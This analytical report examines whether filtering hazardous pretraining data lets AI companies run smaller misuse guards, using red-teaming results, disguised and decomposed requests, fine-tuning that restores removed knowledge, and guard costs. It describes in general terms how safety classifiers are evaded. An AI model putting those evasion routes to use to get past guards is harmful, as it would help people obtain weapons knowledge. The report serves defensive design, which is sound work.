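Real scores may not follow bell curves, and HaloGuard's results are another reason not to rely too heavily on the bell-curve model. The larger version of HaloGuard improved mainly by missing fewer harmful requests, with recall rising by 1.7 points and precision by only 0.5. This suggests that the main benefit of a larger guard isn't always fewer false alarms on harmless requests, at least at the lenient thresholds that benchmarks allow.

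The model also gives a rough estimate of how much filtering the generator could ease the guard's task. In the earlier worked example, filtering let the company accept a miss rate of 10% instead of 1%. With false positives held at 0.05%, this lowers the required distance *d* by about 19%, from 5.62 to 4.57. The reduction is modest because the company's honest users still ask the same questions, so the limit on false positives stays the same. We can't calculate from the formula how much smaller the guard could be, because that depends on how quickly *d* grows with the guard's size.

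If crude output scored further from harmless text than expert content does, the same guard would have a larger *d* on the filtered generator, and a weaker guard might be enough. But crude output resembles textbooks, so it might score closer to harmless text. Filtering would then reduce how capable the guard must be by less, or not at all.

If the company instead kept its original guard and raised the threshold until the miss rate reached 10%, the number of harmless exchanges flagged in this model would fall from 50,000 to fewer than 1,000. Bell curves are least reliable that far from the centre, so the real improvement could be much smaller. But a company that loses more from blocking scientists than from running the guard might prefer raising the threshold to using a smaller guard.

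## What disguised requests and answers demand of a guard

The case for a less capable guard also depends on disguise not cancelling the gain from filtering. An attacker who expects a guard will try to make the request look innocent, or get the generator to disguise its answer the same way. The guard then has to work out what the text means before it can judge the danger. Filtering limits the generator's knowledge of weapons, but it doesn't make disguised text easier to understand.

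### Why an input guard gains little

An input guard judges what the user writes, so the difficulty of its task depends on the user's skill. A trained biologist can make a request for help with a weapon look like vaccine research, no matter how little knowledge the generator has.

Attackers with less training can get help with the wording. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in their guards, some participants used other language models to develop their attacks. A company that filters its own generator's training data can't filter the data used to train those other models.

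The input guard also seems to do much of the blocking. The team replayed a random tenth of the participants' requests and measured how many produced a harmful answer. About 14% succeeded against a generator with only its own safety training, 2% with an input guard added, and 0.5% with an output guard as well. These figures don't show how much the output guard would have stopped by itself. But in this system, even if the output guard could have been much less capable, the company would still have needed a strong input guard.

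*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some contrived models, no input guard that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Larger guards and unfamiliar disguises

A guard's size seems to matter more for disguised requests than for plain ones. Sharma and colleagues compared guards of five sizes and included disguises that were missing from the training data. Input guards did worse on these than on familiar disguises, but the gap was smaller for larger guards.

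*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guards from 17 developers. Some were specialised classifiers, and others were general-purpose language models prompted to judge each text. On undisguised requests and answers, the best specialised guards caught about as much as the best general models. On disguised requests, the general models had a higher median detection rate on three of four test sets.

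The general models also made fewer mistakes on harmless requests written in the same disguises. The median specialised guard flagged 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Waibl and colleagues suggest that specialised guards react to the unusual form of a request rather than its purpose. Few honest users write this way, so the rates on ordinary traffic would be much lower. The comparison covers only five specialised guards.

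The team found that, within families of general models, newer or larger versions mostly flagged fewer harmless requests but rarely caught more attacks. This could just reflect a different threshold. The distance *d* from the bell-curve model in the previous section combines both error rates, so it roughly shows whether a model has become better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

| Model used as a guard | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Distance *d* |
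|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 1.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 2.2 |

Ministral 14B caught fewer attacks than the 3-billion-weight version, but it separated attacks from harmless requests considerably better. With a lower threshold for flagging, it could probably have caught more attacks than the smaller model while flagging fewer harmless requests. The two GPT models differ mainly in how readily they flag a request. The rates are averages over several test sets, so small differences in *d* mean little.

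The Ministral result suggests that a larger guard can be worth having for disguised requests. Filtering the generator's training data leaves those requests unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the larger guard's advantage.

### Harmful questions in harmless parts

A user can also split a dangerous question into individually harmless parts without disguising any of them. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes how the answers can together reveal something the generator would refuse to say. A guard that checks each question separately may find nothing to flag. The paper proposes limiting how much forbidden information the answers may leak, but finds that such defences also make the model less useful to honest users.

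A guard that sees the whole conversation has a better chance of catching disguised requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 guard set-ups on artificial conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. In the harmful conversations, the user had divided one task into 3 to 13 requests. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, guards that judged the agent's latest action in context gave the harmful one a higher score about 95% of the time.

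These guards were much worse at choosing when to intervene. A useful warning had to come between the agent's first harmful action and its completion of the task, and every set-up often missed that period. Pramod and colleagues also allowed the guards to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a public chatbot. The tasks were general computer work rather than weapons research, so although the results show that context helps, they don't show how much expertise a weapons guard would need.

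Separate conversations are harder still, because the guard must work out which ones belong together before it can judge them. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 22 million weights to find questions that serve the same hidden purpose, and it did this better than much larger models built to match text by topic. Training for the task therefore made up for the model's small size in linking the questions, but a separate guard still had to judge them.

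Some companies already combine information in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI reports testing it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent.

Filtering could help against divided questions if it removed the facts that the parts ask for. Liao and colleagues give a formula that makes this condition clearer. Let *R* be the chance that a model's answers to *k* harmless-looking questions combine into something forbidden. Let *R*\* be the same chance for answers that match the patterns in the training data perfectly, and let Δ measure how far the model's answers depart from those patterns. Then

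|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

A model that has learned its training data well must therefore have a risk close to *R*\*. Filtering lowers *R*\* only if it removes the necessary ingredients. A filter aimed at documents about weapons may leave in many of those ingredients, because the individual facts can come from ordinary chemistry or biology.

The formula is more useful for explaining the condition than for estimating a real model's risk. With five questions, the right-hand side reaches 1 once Δ is 0.4 nats per answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information), and the formula then gives no useful limit. That is a small departure for an answer of several paragraphs.

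The team also ran a small experiment that resembles imperfect filtering. They included the supporting facts for 100 everyday how-to instructions in the training data but left out the instructions themselves. Larger models assigned the missing instructions a higher probability. If the same holds for dangerous subjects, a filter that removes complete instructions but not their components may leave larger generators with more of the dangerous capability.

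### Answers that make sense only beside the request

Similarly, an output guard can miss a harmful answer that looks harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's older system, which judged requests and answers separately. They also found requests whose danger was clear only once the generator began to answer.

Sharma and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They trained their input guard to block requests written to get an answer that couldn't be understood on its own. The output guard therefore relied on the input guard, and filtering the training data doesn't make the input guard's task easier.

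An exchange classifier should catch more of these answers because it also reads the request. In results published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared several systems by paying outside testers to seek answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted a high-risk failure when a single attack method obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

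| System | Generator it protected | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade that begins with an activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

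The failure rate fell by about half when an exchange classifier replaced the separate guards. The exchange classifier also flagged a smaller share of ordinary traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, so the lower failure rate did not come from stricter flagging overall.

However, two failures are too few to establish the difference. If both systems were equally robust and the failures were independent, the exchange classifier would still have about a 25% chance of having two or fewer of the 15 failures. The later systems strengthen the evidence. Together, the three systems that read both sides had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, and a split this favourable to them would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under the same assumptions. But the team changed the questions and payments between rounds, and the later guards were newer models.

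The exchange classifier's failures were also less severe. Four attacks on the separate guards got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and testers reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

The guards in the first two systems also differed in size. Anthropic fine-tuned the older input guard and the exchange classifier from the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the older output guard was smaller. The exchange classifier was therefore both larger than the older output guard and able to see the requests, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The systems also used different generators, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier tests had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its guards.

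All of these systems could be beaten. Experts working outside the payment programme found methods that beat the cascade of two exchange classifiers on most questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Whether filtering lets a guard be less capable depends mainly on whether disguised crude output is easier to catch than disguised expert content. A guard has to work out what a disguised answer means and then decide whether it is dangerous. Filtering can make only the second step easier. If working out the meaning is most of the difficulty, a guard for crude output must be almost as capable as a guard for expert content.

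The earlier tests by Sharma and colleagues could help settle this. Participants sought answers to ten questions, and the number of successful reports ranged from 4 for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest. If the guards failed most often on the questions that needed more expertise, expertise would matter even when requests and answers are disguised. The published results don't sort the questions by the expertise they needed.

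An activation probe is another way to read disguised text. The generator has to understand a disguised request to answer it, so its internal states may contain the meaning that the wording hides. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than either alone. A very small guard can therefore contribute a lot even if the generator's training data is unfiltered.

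But a probe may be less precise on a filtered generator, as the medical experiments suggested. The probe in these tests already flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### What disguise costs the generator

A generator needs general abilities, such as reading closely and following unusual instructions, to understand disguised requests and write disguised answers. It learns these abilities from ordinary text, which hazard filtering leaves in. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss on general tests, which included reading comprehension and common sense. They did not test disguised answers, but a filter that removes virology papers is unlikely to remove the ability to write them.

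Handling disguised text can still make the generator less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one method of disguise and 49% under another.

The loss is larger after correcting for guessing in the same way as for the WMDP scores. The model's corrected accuracy was about 66% when the questions were asked normally, 10% under the first disguise and 32% under the second. An attacker who used the first disguise would have lost most of the benefit of having a capable model.

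Disguise offers some protection because it makes a model's answers less accurate, but this protection is weakening. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less accuracy to disguise, with average losses of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A company therefore can't assume that disguised answers from its next generator will be poor.

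Lower accuracy may also make an answer easier to catch. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, output guards did better on answers to requests in unfamiliar disguises than in familiar ones. They suggest that unfamiliar disguises were more likely to damage the generator's answers, and that damaged answers looked more suspicious. They also note that the disguises were new mainly to the input guard, so there was less reason for the output guard to do badly.

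If poor answers look suspicious, a filtered generator's answers might be easier to catch too. But a guard that detects the confused text that a disguise causes might be no better at catching the fluent mistakes of a generator that lacks the facts.

### What a disguised request gets from a filtered generator

The best reply to the argument from disguise is that getting past the guard doesn't help an attacker if the generator lacks the knowledge they want. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with two kinds of prompt designed to draw out hidden knowledge. The prompts recovered little, especially on questions that didn't present the answer options together. The models had no refusal training and no guard, so their low scores came from a lack of knowledge.

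After filtering, an input guard's misses can therefore do less harm, just as an output guard's can. This supports accepting more misses, which may allow a smaller input guard, even though disguised requests are as hard to recognise as before.

Filtering also protects against an attacker who keeps looking for disguises that reduce the generator's accuracy less, because no disguise can supply a fact that the generator never learned and can't work out.

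The reply is weaker when a request doesn't depend on missing facts. An attacker may ask for harmless facts that the filter left in, or provide a dangerous document and ask the generator to explain it. The guard then has to recognise the purpose of the request, or the danger in the answer, with little help from filtering. (See "When the filtered model regains the knowledge".)

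## When the filtered model regains the knowledge

A less capable guard is enough for a filtered generator only while the generator lacks the removed knowledge. Once people are using the generator, further training can put that knowledge into its weights, or a user or search tool can put it into the prompt. The guard may then have to check answers much more expert than those the generator could write when the company chose the guard.

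### Further training on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on the papers collected for WMDP. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

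The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much. The fine-tuning text was only about 0.06% as long as the pretraining text, and someone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. They describe the run as recovering the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues found only a partial recovery, so the $50 covers the run but does not guarantee full recovery.

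In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences. The fine-tuned models matched unfiltered ones on two tests, and fine-tuning the largest model cost no more than about $80. Protein models differ a lot from chatbots, so the cost may be different for a chatbot. But a company can't assume that fine-tuning will always leave a filtered model weaker than an unfiltered one.

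An experiment in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) seems at first to show a much faster recovery. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data of a language model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text and still didn't close the gap.

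The two results probably differ because they measure different things. 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers of the average length in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. A model can't learn medicine from 16 papers, but it can learn how medical papers are worded and organised, which makes the next token easier to predict. The WMDP questions test particular facts, which a model usually can't recall unless it has read them. The WMDP result is therefore the better guide to how expert the generator's answers could become, although neither experiment tested written advice.

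Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the knowledge harder to restore. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only 0.01% of its pretraining tokens.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models in the same way on unrelated text from Wikipedia, the models' scores on the dangerous questions did not rise. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to assume that every customer's model has regained the knowledge.

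### What a company that sells fine-tuning can check

A person who downloads a model's weights can privately train the model on anything. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads the data and the company runs the training, so the company can inspect the data before training and test the model afterwards.

The checks that companies describe don't always cover this risk. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4o and related models. Microsoft screens customers' data before training, then simulates conversations with the finished model. Both checks look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. A collection of virology papers fits none of these categories, so these checks would probably let a customer restore what a hazard filter had removed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes somewhat more relevant measures. OpenAI checks all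 fine-tuned models and may restrict users whose biology or chemistry activity looks suspicious.

A company that filtered its pretraining data already has a more suitable tool in that filter, which it can also run over customers' uploads. The list of terms from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would raise too many false alarms to guard a chatbot. It might work for a fine-tuning service, which handles far fewer jobs than a chatbot handles exchanges, so a person could review the flagged jobs.

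The size of a fine-tuning job could also suggest that a customer is trying to restore the filtered knowledge. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to improve a model's performance on a task. A customer who uploaded thousands of papers on viruses would be unusual, though a drug company might have a good reason.

Customers can also try to make harmful training data look innocent. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent that inspects the data and questions the versions of the model from before and after training. In 160 audits of harmful fine-tuning jobs and 100 of harmless ones, it detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, which is a single false alarm. When they set the threshold to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate fell to 6.2%, so the 56.2%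 figure depends heavily on one audit.

An attempt to restore filtered knowledge may be easier to detect than the attacks in that study, which were mostly meant to undo a model's safety training. A customer can undo safety training with examples that contain no dangerous facts, but to teach the model missing facts, they have to include those facts in some form. Even so, Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised training data as an unsolved problem for fine-tuning services.

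Since inspection will miss some jobs, the company should also test what each fine-tuned model knows. A multiple-choice test like WMDP takes little compute. An unchanged score gives the company some reason to keep the smaller guard for that model, and it can switch to a stronger one if the score has risen. But a model could learn one technique in detail without much change in its average score, so the company might want the stronger guard for any customer who trained on biology, whatever the score.

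OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning on its own platform. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Providers that host open-weight models may still face a harder version of the problem. If a provider runs weights that a customer has already modified, it never sees the training data and has to rely on tests of the model.

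### Text supplied in the prompt

A user can give the generator the missing knowledge without changing its weights. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested the models both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

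The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the ability to read about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly concludes that search tools limit what any safeguard applied during training can guarantee.

The test was easy by design, though, because the model only had to find the answer in a short passage. A person planning an experiment needs to choose among many papers, notice what they leave out and work out why a step failed. Knowledge of the field probably helps with all of this. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at finding answers to specialist questions on the web, and that the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test in large models. The open-book result therefore shows that supplied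 text can make a filtered generator more capable, but not that it can make it as capable as an unfiltered generator with the same text.

One defence, circuit breaking, did work on the open-book test. It disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, and models trained with it often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering protected against both recall from memory and use of supplied text. But when the team fine-tuned the models on the dangerous papers and also gave them the abstracts, every defence and combination of defences failed.

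This failure matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can fine-tune them. A company that hosts its generator and sells no fine-tuning could combine filtering with circuit breaking, and users couldn't train the circuit breaking away. The generator's ceiling might then stay low even when users supply documents, as the case for a smaller guard requires. But honest virologists would get a model that can't help them read their own literature. If the company does sell fine-tuning, even harmless jobs could weaken the defence, because training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking.

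### Whether an answer helps someone who already has the text

The generator may seem to add little if a user has to supply the dangerous document. O'Brien and colleagues made this argument in their footnote about search tools, which a person could use without the model.

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried that the paper had presented filtering too favourably. He thought he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025, when models gave no obvious help to attackers who already had search tools or the relevant data. He now gives his own work as a counterexample, because he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

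O'Brien concluded that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, but the point about agents applies to hosted models too. If a generator mainly saves people from looking things up, a filtered generator given a document adds little beyond what the document contains. If it mainly does the work that follows, such as analysing data, comparing methods and correcting mistakes, it can add a lot even for someone who has read everything. The bacteriophage exercise described earlier supports the second view, since most participants said they couldn't have finished in the time allowed without the model.

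His example comes from programming. The help may be smaller in biology for now, because an agent usually can't test its advice in a laboratory. But the footnote is no longer a good reason for a company to ignore supplied text when it chooses a guard.

### The worked example with the knowledge restored

In the earlier invented example, filtering let a company accept a miss rate of 10% instead of 1%, and still only 6 harmful answers got through in 1,000 attempts.

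Now suppose that every attacker brings expert documents and that these raise the share of useful answers from 6% back to 60%, the figure for the unfiltered generator. With the same guard, the number that get through is

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 60

The company accepted a weaker guard because it expected 6 harmful answers to get through, but 60 do. If it had used an unfiltered generator with the original strong guard, only 6 would have gotten through.

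Not every attacker will have the documents, so how much of the advantage remains depends on how often the generator regains the knowledge. If it does so in a share *q* of attempts, the share of attempts that would produce a useful answer is 0.06 + 0.54*q*.

| Share of attempts that regain the knowledge | Harmful answers at a 10% miss rate | Miss rate needed to keep the number at 6 |
|---|---|---|
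| 0% | 6 | 10% |
| 10% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 33 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 60 | 1% |

If only one attempt in ten regains the knowledge, the number of harmful answers nearly doubles, and the company has to cut the guard's miss rate almost in half. In the bell-curve model used earlier, this cancels about a third of the reduction in required guard capability that filtering allowed. If half of attempts regain the knowledge, more than three-quarters of that reduction is lost.

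The figure of 60 is too high if supplied documents restore only part of the generator's usefulness, or if the answers mostly repeat the documents. It is too low if the guard misses a larger share of expert answers than of crude ones. If it missed 30% of expert answers, for example, 180 would get through. A company that chose its guard by testing it on a filtered generator's unaided answers would have measured the 10% miss rate on crude output.

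That second error would be hard to notice. The guard would meet its target in ordinary tests of the filtered generator, because testers would never see the expert answers that the guard can't recognise. The company would find the problem only if it repeated the tests with expert documents in the prompt.

### Sizing the guard to the ceiling users can reach

The example suggests a rule: a company should size the guard to the highest ceiling that users can reach through the service, instead of the ceiling of the generator as shipped. In the notation of the earlier example, let *N* be the number of attempts and *H* the number of harmful answers the company is prepared to accept. Let *u*ᵣ be the share of attempts that would produce a useful answer if attackers made the best use of every tool, upload and training option on offer. The miss rate *m* then has to satisfy

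*m* ≤ *H* / (*N* × *u*ᵣ)

With *H* = 6 and *N* = 1,000, the limit is 10% when *u*ᵣ is 6% and 1% when *u*ᵣ is 60%. The company should also measure *m* on the kind of answers attackers could get with those tools.

The rule is cautious because it treats every attacker as well prepared. A company could use the average instead, as in the table above, if it knew how many of its attackers brought documents, but it will rarely know this. The people most likely to succeed with a weapon are also the most likely to bring documents.

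Filtering still helps under this rule if it lowers *u*ᵣ. Suppose that, given the same expert documents, an unfiltered generator would be useful in 60% of attempts and a filtered one in 40%. The company could then accept a miss rate of 1.5% instead of 1%, still much lower than the 10% calculated from the generator's unaided answers. A researcher could measure the real figures by giving filtered and unfiltered versions of a large generator the same search tools and the same long tasks, then having experts grade the results.

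The rule gives different answers for different products:

| Service | What can raise the ceiling | Guard needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Passages that users paste into their messages | Possibly a smaller output guard, with a stronger guard for messages that contain long technical passages |
| Chat with search or uploads | Expert documents in the prompt | A guard able to judge expert content and read the documents with the answer |
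| Fine-tuning | New knowledge in the weights, and any documents in the prompt | A guard as strong as an unfiltered generator's, unless tests show that the customer's model has not regained the knowledge |

Even plain chat isn't entirely safe, because an abstract like those used in the open-book test fits easily into one message. The case for a smaller guard is strongest when messages are short and the generator has no tools. It is weaker for the agents many companies now sell, which search the web, read files and work for hours.

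A company can apply the rule to each session instead of the whole product. It knows whether a user has attached a file, switched on search or chosen a fine-tuned model, so it could run the smaller guard by default and the stronger one whenever any of these features is in use. In a cascade, by contrast, the stronger guard runs only after the smaller one flags something suspicious. The company would still have to build and maintain the stronger guard, and its savings would depend on how many sessions used none of these features.

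### Supplied text is visible to the guard

There is a good reply to part of this argument. When a user gives a hosted model a dangerous document, the document goes through the company's servers, so a guard can read it too.

Supplying the document may even make the exchange easier to flag. Small classifiers were good at recognising undisguised scientific text on a dangerous subject, and a long technical paper contains more such text than a short question does. The document can also supply some of the knowledge the guard lacks. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract at hand. A guard with little knowledge of biology could probably use the same abstract to detect when an answer repeats or applies the paper's content.

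The guard would still have to decide whether the paper is dangerous. Honest virologists upload many of the same papers, so a guard that blocked every answer about them would make the service useless to those scientists. Users can also disguise documents, just as they can disguise requests. Seeing the document helps the guard identify the subject, but it helps much less in telling an attacker from a scientist.

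The reply also depends on the type of guard. An exchange classifier can read the document if the company includes it with the request, but an output guard reads only the answer. A company that keeps a small output guard because it has filtered the training data therefore needs another guard to read what users supply. The small output guard is then safe partly because a more capable guard does that harder task.

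Because the company runs the search tool, it can also check each page before the generator reads it. It could reuse the filter that removed documents from the pretraining data. The filter could be fairly strict, since a false alarm would lose the user one search result instead of a whole answer. This would keep the generator's ceiling closer to where filtering the pretraining data left it, although the generator might still combine facts from pages that are individually harmless.

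After fine-tuning, the generator can answer a customer's short question from memory, with no document in the exchange to alert or inform the guard. The guard has to recognise expert content from its own knowledge, just as it would with an unfiltered generator. Fine-tuning restored less of the knowledge than supplied text did in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, but whatever it restores is harder for a guard to catch.

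### Opening specialist databases to trusted users

The ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. In another footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter the generator's training data, keep the sensitive literature in separate databases, and let the generator consult them only when working for trusted users. The generator could then give vetted scientists expert help without knowing the subject when it serves anyone else.

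The guard could then differ between the two groups, as in the earlier proposals for separate public and specialist models. Unlike a second model trained on the removed text, a database is easy to update, and the company can withdraw a user's access at once.

Companies already vary access in a similar way for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its Daybreak programme began offering two levels of access in August 2026 to approved defenders, who use the models to find and fix security flaws. These levels determine which models people can use rather than which documents a filtered model can read, but both approaches require the company to vet its users.

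Closing the databases to the public only stops the company from supplying the dangerous text. The public can still upload papers found elsewhere, and much of the literature a filter removes is in ordinary journals. The arrangement therefore justifies a smaller guard for the public only if the company also restricts uploads and search, or runs a stronger guard when people use them. It would work best for material that is hard to get elsewhere, such as unpublished data or the detailed knowledge of a few laboratories.

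## How much money a smaller guard would save

Switching to a smaller guard can't save more than the current guard costs to run, and that cost has fallen sharply since early 2025. For the companies with the cheapest guards, the possible saving is now a small part of the cost of serving the generator.

### From almost a quarter of the serving cost to about 1%

According to Anthropic, its first system of separate input and output guards added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve its models. The exchange classifier that replaced them was harder to get past but used 50% more computing than they did. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing in two steps, first with a cascade of two classifiers and then with a cascade that begins with an activation probe. They report each system's computing as a multiple of what the original guards used, so multiplying that figure by 23.7% gives roughly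 how much the system adds to the generator's own computing.

| System | Cost relative to the first system | Share of the generator's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Cascade that begins with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the last system's cost at roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4, close to the calculated figure.

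The guard's share of the running cost depends on the generator as well as the guard. If a guard adds 1% to the cost of running a large generator, it adds about 5% to the cost of running one that costs a fifth as much. A company that serves small, cheap models would save a larger share of its costs by using a smaller guard.

### How a cascade saves computing

The cost of a two-stage cascade follows a formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025):

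*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

Here *C*₁ is the cost of running the first classifier on an exchange, *C*₂ is the cost of running the second, and *f* is the share of exchanges that the first passes to the second.

In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, the first was about a third of the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange it checks, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on every exchange. Halving the size of the second would cut the guard's cost by only about 12%.

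The first classifier can be fairly weak because it doesn't block anything. A false alarm only triggers a second check. But an attack that it misses never reaches the better classifier, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets.

The cascade accounted for only part of the savings. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but rebuilding the second classifier from a newer, more efficient model would have cut the cost threefold without a cascade, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. Companies can expect further savings from more efficient models, whether or not they filter their training data.

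### How activation probes save more

As a generator processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which the system normally uses once and discards. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the average score over recent tokens is too high, the system passes the exchange to a separate classifier. Averaging keeps one odd token from triggering this.

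The probe takes little extra computation because it reuses what the generator has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In the month of real traffic that produced the 0.05% flag rate mentioned earlier, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and cleared about 99% of those exchanges.

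Nearly all the cost of the second classifier therefore comes from checking exchanges that turn out to be acceptable. Filtering the generator's training data doesn't change what honest users ask, so it probably wouldn't change *f* much. To save computing, the company would have to make the second classifier smaller or deliberately send it fewer exchanges.

In the earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, probes detected biological weapons requests about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computing as the generator. Another method, which retrained only the last layer of a copy of the generator, did slightly better than a classifier that used 25% as much. The team warned that nobody had yet attacked these probes directly. Anthropic's later paid tests of the cascade partly fill that gap, since the testers were attacking a system that included a probe.

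### Similar designs at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was using a two-stage design by 2025. Its system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology and a more expensive one that runs only if it is. The first stage needs little expertise, but every ordinary biology question goes on to the second, so this design costs more for a company with many biologists among its users.

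Google's probes are closer to Anthropic's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they performed better than language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

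### A service that spends 100 units on inference

Suppose a company spends 100 units on inference (running the trained model) over a generator's lifetime, and that filtering would let it shrink every separate classifier in its guard to a third of the size without increasing harm. The second assumption is generous, given the evidence on disguised requests and supplied documents.

The company would save about 24 units with the single exchange classifier, which costs 35.6 units. It would save 4.4 units with the cascade of two classifiers and about 0.6 with the cascade that begins with a probe.

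Filtering also costs money. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the generator did. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The share would probably be lower for a bigger generator, because training it takes more computing per token, while the same small classifier could still do the filtering.

If training the generator cost 20 units, filtering at 0.83% of that would cost about 0.17 units, and the company would save about 0.4 units net. For a company that spends $1 billion on inference, that is about $4 million, a worthwhile saving that could easily disappear.

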